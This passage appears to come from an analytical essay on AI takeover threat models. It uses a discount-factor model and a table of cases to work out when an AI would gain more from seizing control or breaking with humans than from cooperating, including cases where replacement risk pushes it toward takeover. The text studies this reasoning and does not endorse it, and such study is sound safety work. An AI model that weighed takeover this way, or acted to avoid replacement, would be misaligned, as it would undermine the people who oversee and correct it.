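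Redwood Research's doubt about whether a model's separate actions would share the gains of a takeover also applies here. If the action that loses 5 by starting an attempt is a different party from the actions that collect the gains, no value of δ makes the attempt worthwhile for it. It would need a promise that later actions would compensate it, instead of patience.

The rule can be useful even if an AI's preferences are messy. Forethought expects real AIs' choices to be inconsistent and dependent on context, and argues that a general tendency to prefer a likely modest salary to an unlikely conquest would be enough for deals. Similarly, caring more about the future can shift an AI's choices towards *y* even if the AI never calculates δ. But messy preferences make the thresholds imprecise. A measured δ of 0.74 does not show that an AI is safe just because a model puts the threshold at 0.75,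 and in practice nobody knows *x* or *y* to within a factor of two.

### Cases

The numerical cases use the payoffs already introduced, and "pays" means that breaking with people is worth more to the AI than cooperating.

| Situation | c, x, y | What patience does |
|---|---|---|
| Quick gain from betrayal, and the other side can still punish | 3, 5, 1 | Supports cooperation; betrayal pays only below δ = 0.5 |
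| Costly arms race that a final victory would end | 20, 5, 50 | Favours fighting, which pays above δ = 0.33 |
| Takeover with a 30% chance of success | 1, −5, 3 | Favours control, which pays above δ = 0.75 |
| The same takeover, lasting ten periods | 1, −5, 3 | Favours control only above δ = 0.97 |
| The same takeover, by an AI with nothing to lose | 1, 0, 3 | Favours control above δ = 0.33 |
| Takeover with a 5% chance, secure employment | 1, −5, 0.5 | Makes no difference; the attempt never pays |
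| Takeover with a 5% chance, 10% replacement risk | 1, −5, 0.5 | Favours control above δ = 0.96 |
| Immediate and lasting gains both exceed cooperation | 1, 2, 5 | Makes no difference; breaking pays at any δ |
| Strongly risk-averse AI that trusts payment more than its own odds | Gains capped | Supports cooperation by making late payment cheaper |
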